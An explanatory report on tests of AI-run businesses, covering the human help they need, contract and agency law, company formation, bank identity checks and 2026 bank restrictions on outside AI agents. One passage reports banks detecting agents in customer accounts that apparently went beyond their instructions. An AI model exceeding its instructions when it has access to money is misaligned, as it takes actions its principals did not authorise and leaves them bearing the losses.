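# Human proxies, legal personhood and banking rules in tests of autonomous AI commerce

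## Why does a test of AI money-making still need people?

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a new test for artificial intelligence in July 2023. Alan Turing's test of 1950 asked whether a machine could pass for a human in a typed conversation. Suleyman thought chatbots had more or less passed it, but that this had taught people little about what they could do. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), he suggested giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to research and design a product, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. Companies and researchers have since run many smaller trials of this kind, from online ventures to physical shops. A real-money test is a trial in which an AI system trades or runs a business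 with actual funds, customers or markets.

Suleyman expected "minimal oversight" of the AI. He wrote that a human would still have to set up the bank account, "approve various points" and "sign on the dotted line", but that "the work would all be done by an AI."

Suleyman's claim that the AI does the work doesn't quite fit his list of what people would still do, because he lists approval with signatures, as though it were also paperwork. Someone who opens a bank account or signs a contract for the AI only lends a name, and doesn't need to know anything about the product. If people did nothing else, the claim would be roughly right. But someone who has to approve a supplier's contract reads it, asks whether the price is sensible and sometimes refuses. That takes judgement, which firms pay managers well for. Suleyman later imagined such an AI handling all the business of an existing company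 while a few managers stayed on to "oversee, double-check, implement", but implementing things is also work in any ordinary sense of the word.

Over the following months he described the human's part in several ways. In Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023), a radio interview, he said that the AI might do the whole job, with perhaps "a little bit of intervention where there are legal requirements". He mentioned no approvals. In the same month he told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that the human would "register a company, manage the bank account". Someone who manages an account, rather than just opening it, sees when cash runs short and can hold back a payment. In his book *The Coming Wave*, he forecast success with "a few minor human interventions" within a year, and probably "fully autonomously within three to five years", as quoted in Bayesian Investor's *The Coming Wave*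 (2023), a blog review. The reviewer cut the book's caveats about bank accounts from the quotation.

Other retellings left out the human. Fortune's news report on the proposal, *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*, covers the product idea, the business plan, the manufacturers and the listing without mentioning that a person would have to do anything. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reported that by January 2026 Suleyman, now head of AI at Microsoft, had himself shortened the question to whether an agent can take $100,000 and "legally turn it into $1 million". That version doesn't mention a person either, but "legally" implies one, because a lawful business needs somebody to hold the account and take responsibility for the contracts.

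Companies that sell AI alternate between saying it can run a business alone and saying it can do so with human help. In *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, Gil (2026) reported that Skyfall AI plans to buy a small online business for up to $1 million and put its software in charge. Skyfall's website advertises agents that "can run a company on their own", but the plan Gil describes is for the AI to run much of the company while human involvement gradually decreases.

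### Whom the law and the bank will deal with

A test of AI money-making needs people partly because AI, however capable, is not a legal person. A legal person is a human being or an organisation that the law treats as able to hold rights and owe duties. According to the Law Commission, which advises the British government on legal reform, a legal person can own property, acquire rights and owe obligations, enter contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name (quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted 'Legal Personality'?*, 2025). Companies have this status, called legal personality, so a customer can sue a company without tracking down its shareholders. The Commission says that "AI does not have legal personality", as reported in New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

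So the AI in Suleyman's test cannot own the $100,000 or be a party to the contract with the factory. Someone else does both, and the AI acts for them. Lawyers call the legal person for whom an agent acts the principal, and the agent's acts bind the principal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out the two usual ways an agent can bind a principal. Either the principal has actually given the agent authority, or the principal's words or conduct have led the other side to reasonably believe so, which lawyers call ostensible authority. Lawyers developed these rules for human agents and have argued for decades over how far they apply to programs.

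Computer scientists and lawyers mean different things by "agent". An AI agent is a software system that takes actions towards a goal. In law, an agent is a person who has agreed to act for a principal and under the principal's control, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that software does not give this agreement. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes agents in computing as tools that add to what we can do, whereas a legal agent extends the principal's legal personality. This report treats an AI agent as a tool of its principal, however much of the thinking it does.

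Banks also have to verify a customer's identity before they open an account, through what are called know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, compares these checks with other identity requirements in commerce. Workers show identification to get a job. A new business registers a unique name, an address and a person others can sue, and banks verify the registration of the businesses they take on. An AI has no passport or registration of its own, so a person supplies theirs.

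That person is a human proxy, someone who performs an act for the AI because the law, a bank or a platform will not accept it from software. The proxy and the principal may be the same individual, as when a founder opens an account in her own name, but often they are different. If a company runs the test, the company is the principal and the proxy is the employee who presents the documents.

Customers can't always find the human proxy named in a bank's files. Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, listed what Suleyman's instruction would involve, including software that controls a bank account, makes contracts, builds a commercial reputation, hires people and answers legal claims. In 2024 she complained that no specific rule required the human behind such an agent to identify themselves to the other side of a deal. A buyer with faulty goods might in principle have someone to sue but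 no cheap way to find out who it was.

### Five kinds of human help

People do more than lend a name in real-money tests. Their roles fall into five kinds, based on what the person supplies.

| Kind of help | What the person supplies | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | A name, an identity or a signature, with no business judgement | A founder shows her passport so that the bank will open the firm's account |
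| Physical labour | Hands and legs | A worker carries the drinks that the AI ordered from a van to the shelf |
| Approval | A yes or a no | A manager reads a $5,000 order that the AI wants to place, and allows it |
| Advice | Knowledge or an opinion | A colleague tells the AI that hot drinks sell badly in July |
| Rescue from a mistake | A correction | An employee sees that the AI has priced a $40 lamp at $4, and changes it |

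Any such act during a test counts as an intervention if it changes what the AI does or what happens to its business. Much of the labour in AI-run shops is carrying work, and the online experiments need very little of it.

Researchers already have scales for the autonomy of AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, finds three approaches: grading the agent by its performance on tasks, by the role it plays towards the user, or by the role the user plays towards it. The third approach, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), is the closest to what a money-making test needs. It names five roles for the user, from the least autonomous agent to the most: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts this scale and gives short definitions that distinguish advice from approval.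 A consultant supplies expertise and preferences to an agent that leads the work, while an approver hears from the agent only when a specified kind of risk requires approval.

But the scale grades a whole system by its typical relation to one user. A business involves many people, and one of them might sign a form, veto an order and repair a botched price list in the same week. The scale also has no separate category for formalities or for physical work such as carrying boxes. Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels with an agent that researches the economic effects of AI. At the consultant level, the agent asks its user which literature to explore more deeply, and asks for help when it needs sign-in credentials that only the user has. Treating these requests alike does little harm in a research task, but in a business test an observer would learn quite different things about the AI from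 a request for a password than from a request for direction.

Feng and colleagues' main argument, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, does apply here. A very able agent has low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every step. So a person's presence in a test is weak evidence that the AI needed one, since the designer may have been cautious or the bank may have required one.

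### Why it matters which kind it was

People read these tests as evidence about whether current AI can act as a general agent, a system that takes a broad goal, makes its own plan and carries it out. This is still disputed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* asks in its headline whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has really demonstrated general intelligence. According to a Fortune (2026) commentary supporting a Delaware proposal on AI-run companies, autonomous commerce "is possible with today's technology". Whether that is true depends on how much human help "autonomous" allows.

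Without a record of what the human and the AI each did, people can interpret a test's result to fit what they already believe about the AI's ability. If an AI turns $100,000 into $1 million and the organisers report that a human gave minor assistance, a sceptic can assume that the human steered the AI away from bad ideas, while a believer can assume that the human only signed a few forms. If the business fails, the believer can blame a human proxy who took a month to open the account, and the sceptic can reply that a competent manager would have planned for the delay.

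In an 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin saw a tension between two of Suleyman's forecasts: that an AI might run a business this profitably within two years, and that there would be no need to slow down AI development for perhaps ten. Suleyman replied that the human oversight in his test was "a sort of cheeky addition, but is very significant", and that a number of things "wouldn't be done completely autonomously". He had other grounds for the ten years, chiefly that he saw no evidence of AI heading towards runaway self-improvement. But his reply relies heavily on the human steps, so it matters what they are. If they are formalities, they aren't evidence of the AI's limits, and a change in banking law would remove them. They might still reassure us, since an AI that needs a signature needs somebody willing to sign, but that safeguard would depend on banking rules, not on what the AI can do.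 If the steps are approvals and running the account, the AI depends on people and doesn't do all the work.

The opposite error is to announce a pass without asking what people did. Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, a newsletter by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, declares that Suleyman's test "is already being passed". Diamandis cites Truth Terminal, an AI agent that the researcher Andy Ayrey released on the social network X in mid-2024. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin, it promoted a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, and the value of its wallet rose above $1 million. Diamandis asks at the outset whether an AI can do this "without you lifting a finger", but he does not say what Ayrey did after the launch or who could move the money, so readers cannot tell from the newsletter whether Truth Terminal passed.

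An organiser who honestly calls human help minor can still mislead, because help that takes little effort can have a large effect. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) discusses Suleyman's instruction and asks whether the agent must periodically seek the user's consent, and if so, in which circumstances and how often. Suppose the agent must seek consent for every large order. It proposes twenty, and the owner approves nineteen and blocks one that would have spent $60,000 of the $100,000 starting capital on unsellable stock. The veto takes ten seconds, and a log that counts interventions would record it as a single line. Test designers who want to limit and count human help therefore have to record what each intervention changed as well as how many there were.

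## What can an AI legally do in business, and what needs a person?

The law doesn't require a person to sign for most of what a small business buys and sells, although Suleyman expected one to "sign on the dotted line" for his AI entrepreneur. For more than two decades, software in the United States has been able to place and accept orders that bind its owner, even if nobody reads the terms. If a person signs every order for stock in a real-money test, it's probably because the test's designers or the supplier wanted that.

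An AI cannot be a party to a contract, but it can carry out the steps that make one. Suppose an AI that runs a shop emails a wholesaler to order 200 cans of cola, and the wholesaler accepts. The wholesaler now has a contract with the company that owns the shop. The company owes the money even if its staff never saw the email, and even if they delete the AI that evening. The AI owes nothing and cannot sue if the cans don't arrive.

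### Contracts that nobody has read

Contract law in the United States is mostly state law. The most relevant rules come from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer.

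Section 14 of the Act covers automated transactions, in which nobody on at least one side routinely reviews what the computer does. Two programs can form a contract by interacting, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A program and a human can also form one, for instance when a shopper clicks a button knowing it will complete the purchase. The Massachusetts legislature (the General Court) enacted these rules almost word for word in *Automated transactions; contracts*.

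The Act's term for such a program is "electronic agent". In their official comments, the commissioners call it a tool and say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

Signatures work the same way. Under section 9, an electronic signature belongs to a person if it was that person's act, and a person's acts include those of their software. The commissioners give the example of three purchase orders that all carry the buyer's signature. The buyer types her name on the first, and an employee with authority types it on the second. Her computer issues the third under her name because she programmed it to reorder when stock runs low. Software cannot sign for itself, because the Act defines an electronic signature as something that a person adopts with the intent to sign, and a "person" here is a human being or an organisation. When nobody was watching, the commissioners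 find that intent in how the machine was programmed and used.

That fits the reordering computer well, since its owner chose the stock level that triggers an order. It fits an AI less well when its only instruction is to make money and it decides by itself to go into garden furniture. The commissioners wrote in 1999 that AI might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to interpret the definition accordingly. They also left ordinary contract law unchanged, so a contract that software makes can still fail for any reason that one made by people could, such as a serious mistake.

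The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, now in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter, has a matching rule. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The rule applies to transactions in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, including many in New York. It requires a person to bind, and other law determines who that person is.

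Neither statute requires anyone to deal with software. The Uniform Act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from their conduct. E-SIGN also leaves private parties free to refuse electronic records. A wholesaler may therefore insist on dealing in person and signing in ink, and a test involving such a wholesaler will need a human proxy because of the wholesaler's business policy rather than a legal requirement.

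An AI's owner is most exposed when the AI makes a mistake. Under section 10 of the Uniform Act, a customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 on an automated website can cancel if the site gave her no chance to correct the error, and if she reports it promptly, follows the seller's reasonable instructions for the goods, and has not benefited from them. The owner gets no such right when the AI orders 1,000 cans instead of 100, which the commissioners class as a system error. Unless the two sides had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, the owner must rely on the contract and the general law of mistake. An employee who spots the order before it goes out may therefore save money that the company could not get back afterwards.

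### The 2024 model law

In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) updated this kind of rule for AI by adopting a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has no force until a country enacts it.

Article 5, which is close to section 14 of the American Act, bars a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed or intervened in its making. The drafters avoided calling what the software does a "decision" because they didn't want to imply that it has a will of its own.

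Article 7 sets out how to attribute an automated system's actions to a person, which E-SIGN leaves open. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for this, that procedure governs. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to perform it. The guide lists factors that may help identify that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. In a typical real-money test, a company rents a model from an AI laboratory and sets it to run a shop. The shop's orders would normally be attributed to the company, which might have a separate claim against the laboratory if the model was defective.

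The Model Law expressly covers systems whose behaviour isn't fixed in advance. The owner cannot disown a system's act solely because its outcome was unexpected. Countries can soften this rule by enacting the optional Article 8, which stops the other side from relying on the act if the owner could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the owner didn't expect it. If a customer talked a shop's AI into selling a $40 lamp for four cents, the shop could refuse to deliver, because no owner would expect that price and the customer would surely know it. If the price were $4, the customer might honestly have taken it for a clearance sale, and the shop would probably have to honour it.

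UNCITRAL's working group also considered a rule for establishing what a business intended or knew when only its software was involved, but decided against it. If an AI keeps selling a batch of chargers after reading an email warning that they catch fire, a judge has to decide whether the company "knew" of the danger.

It is hard to tell how many countries have enacted the Model Law, because a September 2026 overview of enactments by UNCITRAL (2026) has no column for it. More than 90 countries had enacted UNCITRAL's older model law on electronic commerce by the time it adopted this one, so there is an established way to bring such rules into national law. In a May 2026 note, the secretariat of UNCITRAL (2026) set out plans to merge the new and older rules into a single text.

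### Who pays when the AI is wrong

An AI in business will also give false answers to some questions. The best-known ruling on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight. The site's chatbot said that a passenger who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought tickets and applied for the reduced fare within a week. But Air Canada did not allow claims after travel, as stated on a page the chatbot had linked to. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

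Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

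This well-known ruling is narrow. Rivers decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that somebody reasonably relies on and loses money by, and didn't need to decide whether the chatbot had made a contract. Small-claims rulings like this don't bind other courts. Air Canada also relied on terms in its tariff without producing them, and a firm that had shown the tribunal a clear disclaimer might have done better. But any court that follows the rules above would reject the argument that the software is responsible for its own statements, because software can't be sued.

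In *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, Hoppe (2026) warns businesses whose software can spend from a digital wallet that, in the United States, someone other than the AI is responsible even when it does something neither its user nor its developer intended. The trade publication PYMNTS lists the user, the developer and the platform operator among the candidates in *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). It gives the example of an AI that is told to cut transaction costs and routes a payment through an intermediary that creates regulatory trouble.

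### Forming and running a company

Most organisers of a real-money test will want to form a company, so that the business can own its inventory and the founder's savings are not at risk. Company law requires humans at some points where contract law does not.

In Delaware, where many American businesses incorporate, the person who forms a corporation signs and files a short certificate. An AI can draft the certificate, but under section 103 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, the signer acknowledges, under penalty of perjury, that the facts in it are true. The incorporator may be another company, in which case someone signs for that company. The corporation also needs a board, and section 141(b) requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human, so the shareholders cannot elect an AI or another company.

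The British rule on directors is looser. Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person. But a made-up director is now much harder to register. Companies House, the official register, used to take directors' names largely on trust. Since November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity, either with Companies House or through an authorised firm such as an accountant's. The same reform covers the people who ultimately control a company.

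A limited liability company (LLC) is an American type of business that protects its owners from the firm's debts, as a corporation does, but has far fewer rules about who runs it. A Delaware LLC needs no board. Its owners, called members, can manage it or appoint managers, and both members and managers can be companies. An authorised person still has to sign the certificate of formation, but the members can then write an agreement that leaves almost every daily decision to software. The chain of ownership normally ends with a human being. Some lawyers think it could end with nobody, an idea discussed later with the proposals for new legal entities.

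An LLC is more convenient than a corporation for testing an AI's ability, because Delaware law requires so little human activity once the LLC exists. A corporation's director, however, is expected to use her own judgment. She owes the company a duty of loyalty and a duty of care, which includes informing herself of the important facts before a decision. A director who signs whatever the AI puts in front of her isn't doing the job Delaware law requires.

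She may also lose the protection of Section 141(e), which shields directors who rely in good faith on information from the company's officers, employees and committees, or from an expert whom the company chose with reasonable care. Mojica points out in *AI In The C-Suite* that the expert has to be a "person", and that an AI doesn't fit neatly into the other categories either. The statute also lets directors rely on the company's records, which seems to cover a sales ledger kept by an AI but would hardly cover the AI's recommendation to open a second shop.

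In practice, this may not worry a director much. Delaware courts presume that directors acted in good faith, and they hold a board liable for poor oversight only where the failure was systematic. Mojica imagines a board whose AI catches just 40% of illegal payments, and thinks the directors might still escape liability. The only shareholder in a small test company is often the organisation running the test, which is unlikely to sue its own employee for agreeing with the AI. So a director is legally expected to use judgement, but courts rarely check whether she did. Some directors will read the AI's plans and object to them, while others will just sign, so anyone publishing the results of a test should report which its director did.

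### Premises, staff, permits and tax

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act covers real estate because its drafters found no sound reason to exclude it. In principle, an American company's AI can therefore agree by email to rent a room for a shop, if the landlord accepts that. Many landlords also want a guarantee from someone with assets, which a new company run by software will not have. In England, a lease of more than three years must be a deed. A company usually makes a deed by having two officers sign, or one director in front of a witness, so an AI can negotiate the rent but cannot sign the lease.

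Hiring also includes some steps an AI can take and some that need a person. An AI can advertise a job, interview candidates in writing and send an offer that binds the company, which becomes the employer. In the United States, the employer must then examine documents that prove the new worker's identity and right to work, and a person must sign Form I-9 under penalty of perjury. This work takes a few minutes and doesn't require business judgment.

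Permits vary too much by trade and place for a general rule, but those that protect the public often name an individual. In England, for example, a shop that sells alcohol normally needs a designated supervisor who holds a personal licence. An AI can fill in the application but cannot be the supervisor. A test designer can avoid the problem by selling soft drinks instead.

Tax registration requires more than a name. An American business applies to the Internal Revenue Service for an employer identification number, which it usually also needs to open a bank account. The applicant must name a "responsible party", who for a private business must be a human being. The agency defines this as the individual who controls the business and directs its funds, and does not accept a nominee who merely lends a name. An organiser who wants to claim that the AI controlled the money must therefore also tell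 the tax authorities that a person did. Both can be true if the person had the power to take over and never used it, but readers of the result will want to know whether that was the case.

Sworn and notarised documents need a person. A notary is an official who confirms that a signature is genuine. Section 11 of the Uniform Act, and a parallel clause in the U.S. Code, let the notary sign and seal electronically. In the example that the commissioners gave in 1999, the notary still has to be in the room with the buyer and be satisfied about who the buyer is. Most states have since allowed notaries to do this by video, but a human being still has to appear and show identification. An affidavit, which is a written statement under oath, also needs a person. If the AI's supplier sends faulty goods and the company goes to court, a person has to swear to the defects, and she should have examined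 the goods herself.

In the table below, the first column of answers covers work that does not change anyone's legal position. If an act creates a right or a duty, a principal has to take legal responsibility for it. The last column lists steps that the law reserves for humans.

| Business act | Software may do it | Software may do it for a principal | A human must do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research a market or design a product | Yes | | |
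| Draft a contract, form or business plan | Yes | | |
| Order stock or accept a customer's order | | Yes, and the principal owes the money | |
| Answer customers' questions | | Yes, and the firm answers for errors | |
| Pay a supplier | | Yes, from the principal's account | |
| Open a bank account | | It can prepare the application | Someone passes the identity checks |
| Form a company | | It can prepare the papers | Someone signs them |
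| Sit on a company's board | | | Every director in a Delaware corporation, at least one in a UK company |
| Run an LLC from day to day | | Yes, if the members or managers allow it | |
| Rent premises | | It can negotiate, and in the US often agree the lease | Company officers sign a longer English lease |
| Hire a worker | | It can make a binding offer | In the US, someone checks the worker's documents and signs the form |
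| Get a US tax number | | It can fill in the form | The responsible party |
| Get a licence to sell alcohol in England | | It can fill in the form | The designated supervisor |
| Notarise a signature or swear an affidavit | | It can draft the document | The signer appears and proves who she is |

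## Why do banks need a human behind every account?

An American company can't open a bank account until the bank has identified the people behind it, even though software can bind the company to a contract that nobody has read. Federal rules against money laundering require this identification, and many banks add their own requirements. The federal rules, which were not written with AI in mind, call for personal details that no program has, such as a date of birth.

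### Opening the account

Suppose a researcher called Maria forms a Delaware LLC with herself as its only member, so that an AI can run an online shop through it. The bank first applies the customer identification rule, 31 CFR 1020.220. *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, the rule's text on the government's eCFR site, requires a bank to obtain a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account, and a date of birth if the customer is an individual. Here the customer is the LLC, so Maria gives its registered name, a physical business address and its tax number.

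The bank must then verify these details within a reasonable time, using documents such as certified articles of incorporation or other means such as a public database. It needs "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer. If it can't form that belief, its written procedures must cover when to refuse or close the account and when to report the matter to the government. The bank keeps the identifying details for five years after the account closes.

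A company with good documents could pass all of these checks without the bank learning any person's name. The identification rule requires the bank to look into the individuals who control an account only when documents and databases have failed to establish who the customer is. The requirement to name a human comes from a second rule, 31 CFR 1010.230, which covers beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. The bank must identify every individual who owns 25% or more of the company, and one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct it, such as a chief executive or managing member. If ten people owned equal shares, none would meet the ownership threshold, but the company would still have to name someone in control.

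The AI arguably directs Maria's shop, but an "individual" under these rules is a human being. Maria therefore names herself as both the owner and the person in control, as she did when she applied for the company's tax number.

Chase goes beyond the federal minimum. Its *You can open your LLC account at your nearest branch* requires all the members of a member-managed LLC, or all the managers of a manager-managed one, to come to the branch. If one of them is another company, that company must send a representative, so a person still has to attend. They must bring two forms of identification, at least one of them government-issued, along with the LLC's tax number, its formation papers and a document naming its current members or managers. Chase also collects the name, home address, date of birth, tax number, citizenship and percentage share of everyone who owns 10% or more.

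A company can give an employee access to its Chase account without bringing her to the branch, but Chase still collects her home address, date of birth and name as it appears on her government identification. So the AI can't be an authorised user on these terms either.

Some LLCs can apply for an account online. Chase's *You can open your LLC account online* gives the same 10% threshold, and Chase may require the applicant to scan an identity document with a phone camera. An AI could fill in nearly all of the online form if the bank permits it. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports that many banks are still debating whether a bot may complete an application for a customer.

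Chase's questions about the business itself are more awkward for a real-money test. The applicant has to state what the company does, where it sells, where its suppliers are, its annual sales, and the types and volumes of transactions it expects. In Suleyman's proposal, the AI chooses a product after it receives the money, so nobody knows where the suppliers will be when Maria opens the account. She could let the AI plan first and copy its answers onto the form, which would keep her role a formality. If she makes up a plausible business instead, the bank may compare the AI's later payments with the business she described.

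Banks also screen customers against government lists, including the lists of known or suspected terrorists covered by the identification rule. Separately, they check both customers and payments against sanctions lists published by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). Chase normally takes only passport details from a foreign owner who doesn't have to attend, but it scans the passport itself if the owner is a citizen of what it calls an "OFAC country".

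The neighbouring section in eCFR requires banks to keep monitoring accounts after they open, so that they find and report suspicious transactions, and to update customer information where the risk justifies it. Suppose Maria told the bank that the business sells greeting cards to local customers, and in its third week the AI tries to send $40,000 to a lamp factory in Shenzhen. The bank may hold the payment and phone her. She has to explain a decision she didn't make, and if her explanation gets the payment released, she has intervened in the test. If the bank files a suspicious activity report, the law forbids it to tell her, so the AI could lose its account without anyone in the test learning why.

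### Looser ownership rules in America, tighter ones in Europe

The United States has recently loosened its rules on disclosing company ownership, but mostly those that apply outside banking. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, so the requirement covered only foreign companies registered to do business there. In February 2026 it also stopped requiring banks to identify a company's owners again each time an existing customer opens another account.

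Neither change lets a new company open its first account without naming a human. The bank's file may now be one of the few records of who is behind an AI's shop, because Delaware doesn't ask for members' names when an LLC forms and FinCEN no longer collects them.

The European Union is moving the other way. Its anti-money-laundering regulation, Regulation 2024/1624, applies from 10 July 2027 and will bind banks directly in every member state, whereas earlier directives left each country to write its own law. The ownership threshold is also 25%, though the European Commission can lower it for riskier kinds of company. Control by other means, such as the power to appoint most of the board, counts too. If a bank exhausts every means of identifying a beneficial owner without finding one, it must identify the company's senior managers, who are also human. Banks must also identify anyone who acts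 for the company and check that it has authorised them. The EU is keeping its central ownership registers, which banks have to consult.

For Maria, the practical difference would be small, because both systems ultimately require her name and passport. But a European organiser who tried to hide the human behind a chain of companies would have to deceive a public register as well as a bank.

### Why skill doesn't help

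None of these checks measures competence, so an AI could keep better books than most shopkeepers and still fail them all. FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements* traces the identification rule to section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001. The rule's sample notice to customers says its purpose is to help the government "fight the funding of terrorism and money laundering activities". A name on file helps with that only if investigators can use it to find a person, question them, freeze their assets and perhaps prosecute them.

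The usual penalties for misusing an account do not work on software. An AI owns nothing that a court could seize, and prison cannot punish a program that its operator can delete and reinstall. A bank can recognise a banned fraudster by her passport if she comes back, but a banned AI model could apply again a minute later under one new name or a thousand.

The checks work less well on humans than this suggests. Criminals pay people to front for them, and a front who knows nothing about the business can't help an investigator much. An investigator might learn more from an AI's log of instructions and payments, which is a reason for banks to record the agent alongside the customer. *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance*, an opinion piece in American Banker, proposes roughly this under the name "know your agent". But it concerns agents that act on behalf of customers, so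 banks would still have a customer to identify.

American regulations already cover accounts for things that aren't legal persons. If someone opens an account for a civic club with no legal status, the identification rule defines the customer as the individual who opens it. The same goes for an adult who opens an account for a child. This principle would presumably apply to an AI too, so if Maria opened an account for her AI, the customer would be Maria, not the AI.

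### The restrictions of autumn 2026

An organiser who has passed the checks might give the AI her login. In October 2026 several of the largest American financial firms said they would not accept that.

JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, set out the bank's position on outside AI agents in an earnings discussion on 13 October (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*). He said letting in just any outside agent was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Dunya News, 2026, *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*). Citi does not let third-party agents log in to customers' accounts or carry out transactions (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Bank of America is limiting agents' access until it has worked out who is liable for the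 payments they authorise, and it thinks a human should approve money leaving an account. Morgan Stanley and the brokerage Charles Schwab also block outside agents.

Most of these firms object more to agents moving money than to agents seeing balances. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that authorised connections can still read balances. Citi's customers can still give certain data-sharing services read-only access. So an AI in a test could read its balance but still need a person to pay an invoice.

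Evidence that agents have misbehaved inside accounts is thin. On 22 October, Axios reported that banks had detected agents in customers' accounts, some of which seemed to go beyond their instructions. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately verify those detections, and a person familiar with Morgan Stanley told Dunya News' source that the bank had seen no rogue agents. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), an Axios reporter said many cases would just be customers breaking a bank's terms of service by giving a password to an agent the bank hadn't vetted. The scale is also unclear. PYMNTS put Schwab's blocks of Meta's Muse agent at dozens a week, which may well be consistent with chief executive Richard Wurster's comment about blocked agents in general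 that "it's not many".

Banks also have a commercial interest in keeping outside agents from moving customers' money. Albu notes that American lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. That would benefit customers but cost banks, which profit from low-interest deposits. JPMorgan is meanwhile building its own tool to move customers' spare cash. The banks' security worries may be sincere, but they would have this commercial incentive even without those worries.

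### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

A bank can't block an agent it fails to notice, so in November several banks addressed who bears the losses. Citi (2026) added a section to its online user agreement that cautions customers against using third-party AI agents and covers customers' responsibility for what the agents do. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a blog post that relays a TechCrunch report, says that if an agent leaks a Citi customer's login or is hacked, the customer is responsible for what the hackers do. It also reports that PNC changed its terms in the same week and Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning. The banks say they won't reverse a transaction that an automated assistant started, even if it was a mistake.

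Citi exempts its own AI agents from the added liability, so a customer's risk depends partly on whose software she uses, even for the same task.

Courts may not enforce all of these terms against consumers. Regulation E, a federal rule, limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers to $50 if she reports the problem within two days. It doesn't cover payments she authorised. *AI in banking*, published by Backbase, which sells software to banks, gives the example of a man who lends a friend his card to buy a sandwich, and the friend buys a Tesla. The man can't make the bank pay. An agent that overspends is a lot like that friend, so its user may have to bear the loss too. A payment made by a hacker who breaks into the agent is more likely to count as unauthorised. Federal law doesn't let a bank's contract waive a consumer's rights under these rules, so a court might refuse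 to enforce Citi's terms in that case.

Lawyers expect such disputes to reach court, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses from AI agents onto customers.

None of this will help Maria much, because Regulation E covers accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes, and hers belongs to a company. Business accounts often have separate agreements, so she has to read her own. Under state commercial law, a business generally bears the loss if it authorised the payment, and often also if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith. If her AI pays a fake supplier $8,000, the company has probably lost the money.

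### Payments tied to a verified customer

Card networks and payment firms have been building ways for an agent to pay without using anyone's password. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* mentions Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets approved agents make card payments. It uses tokens, substitute card numbers that work only in set circumstances.

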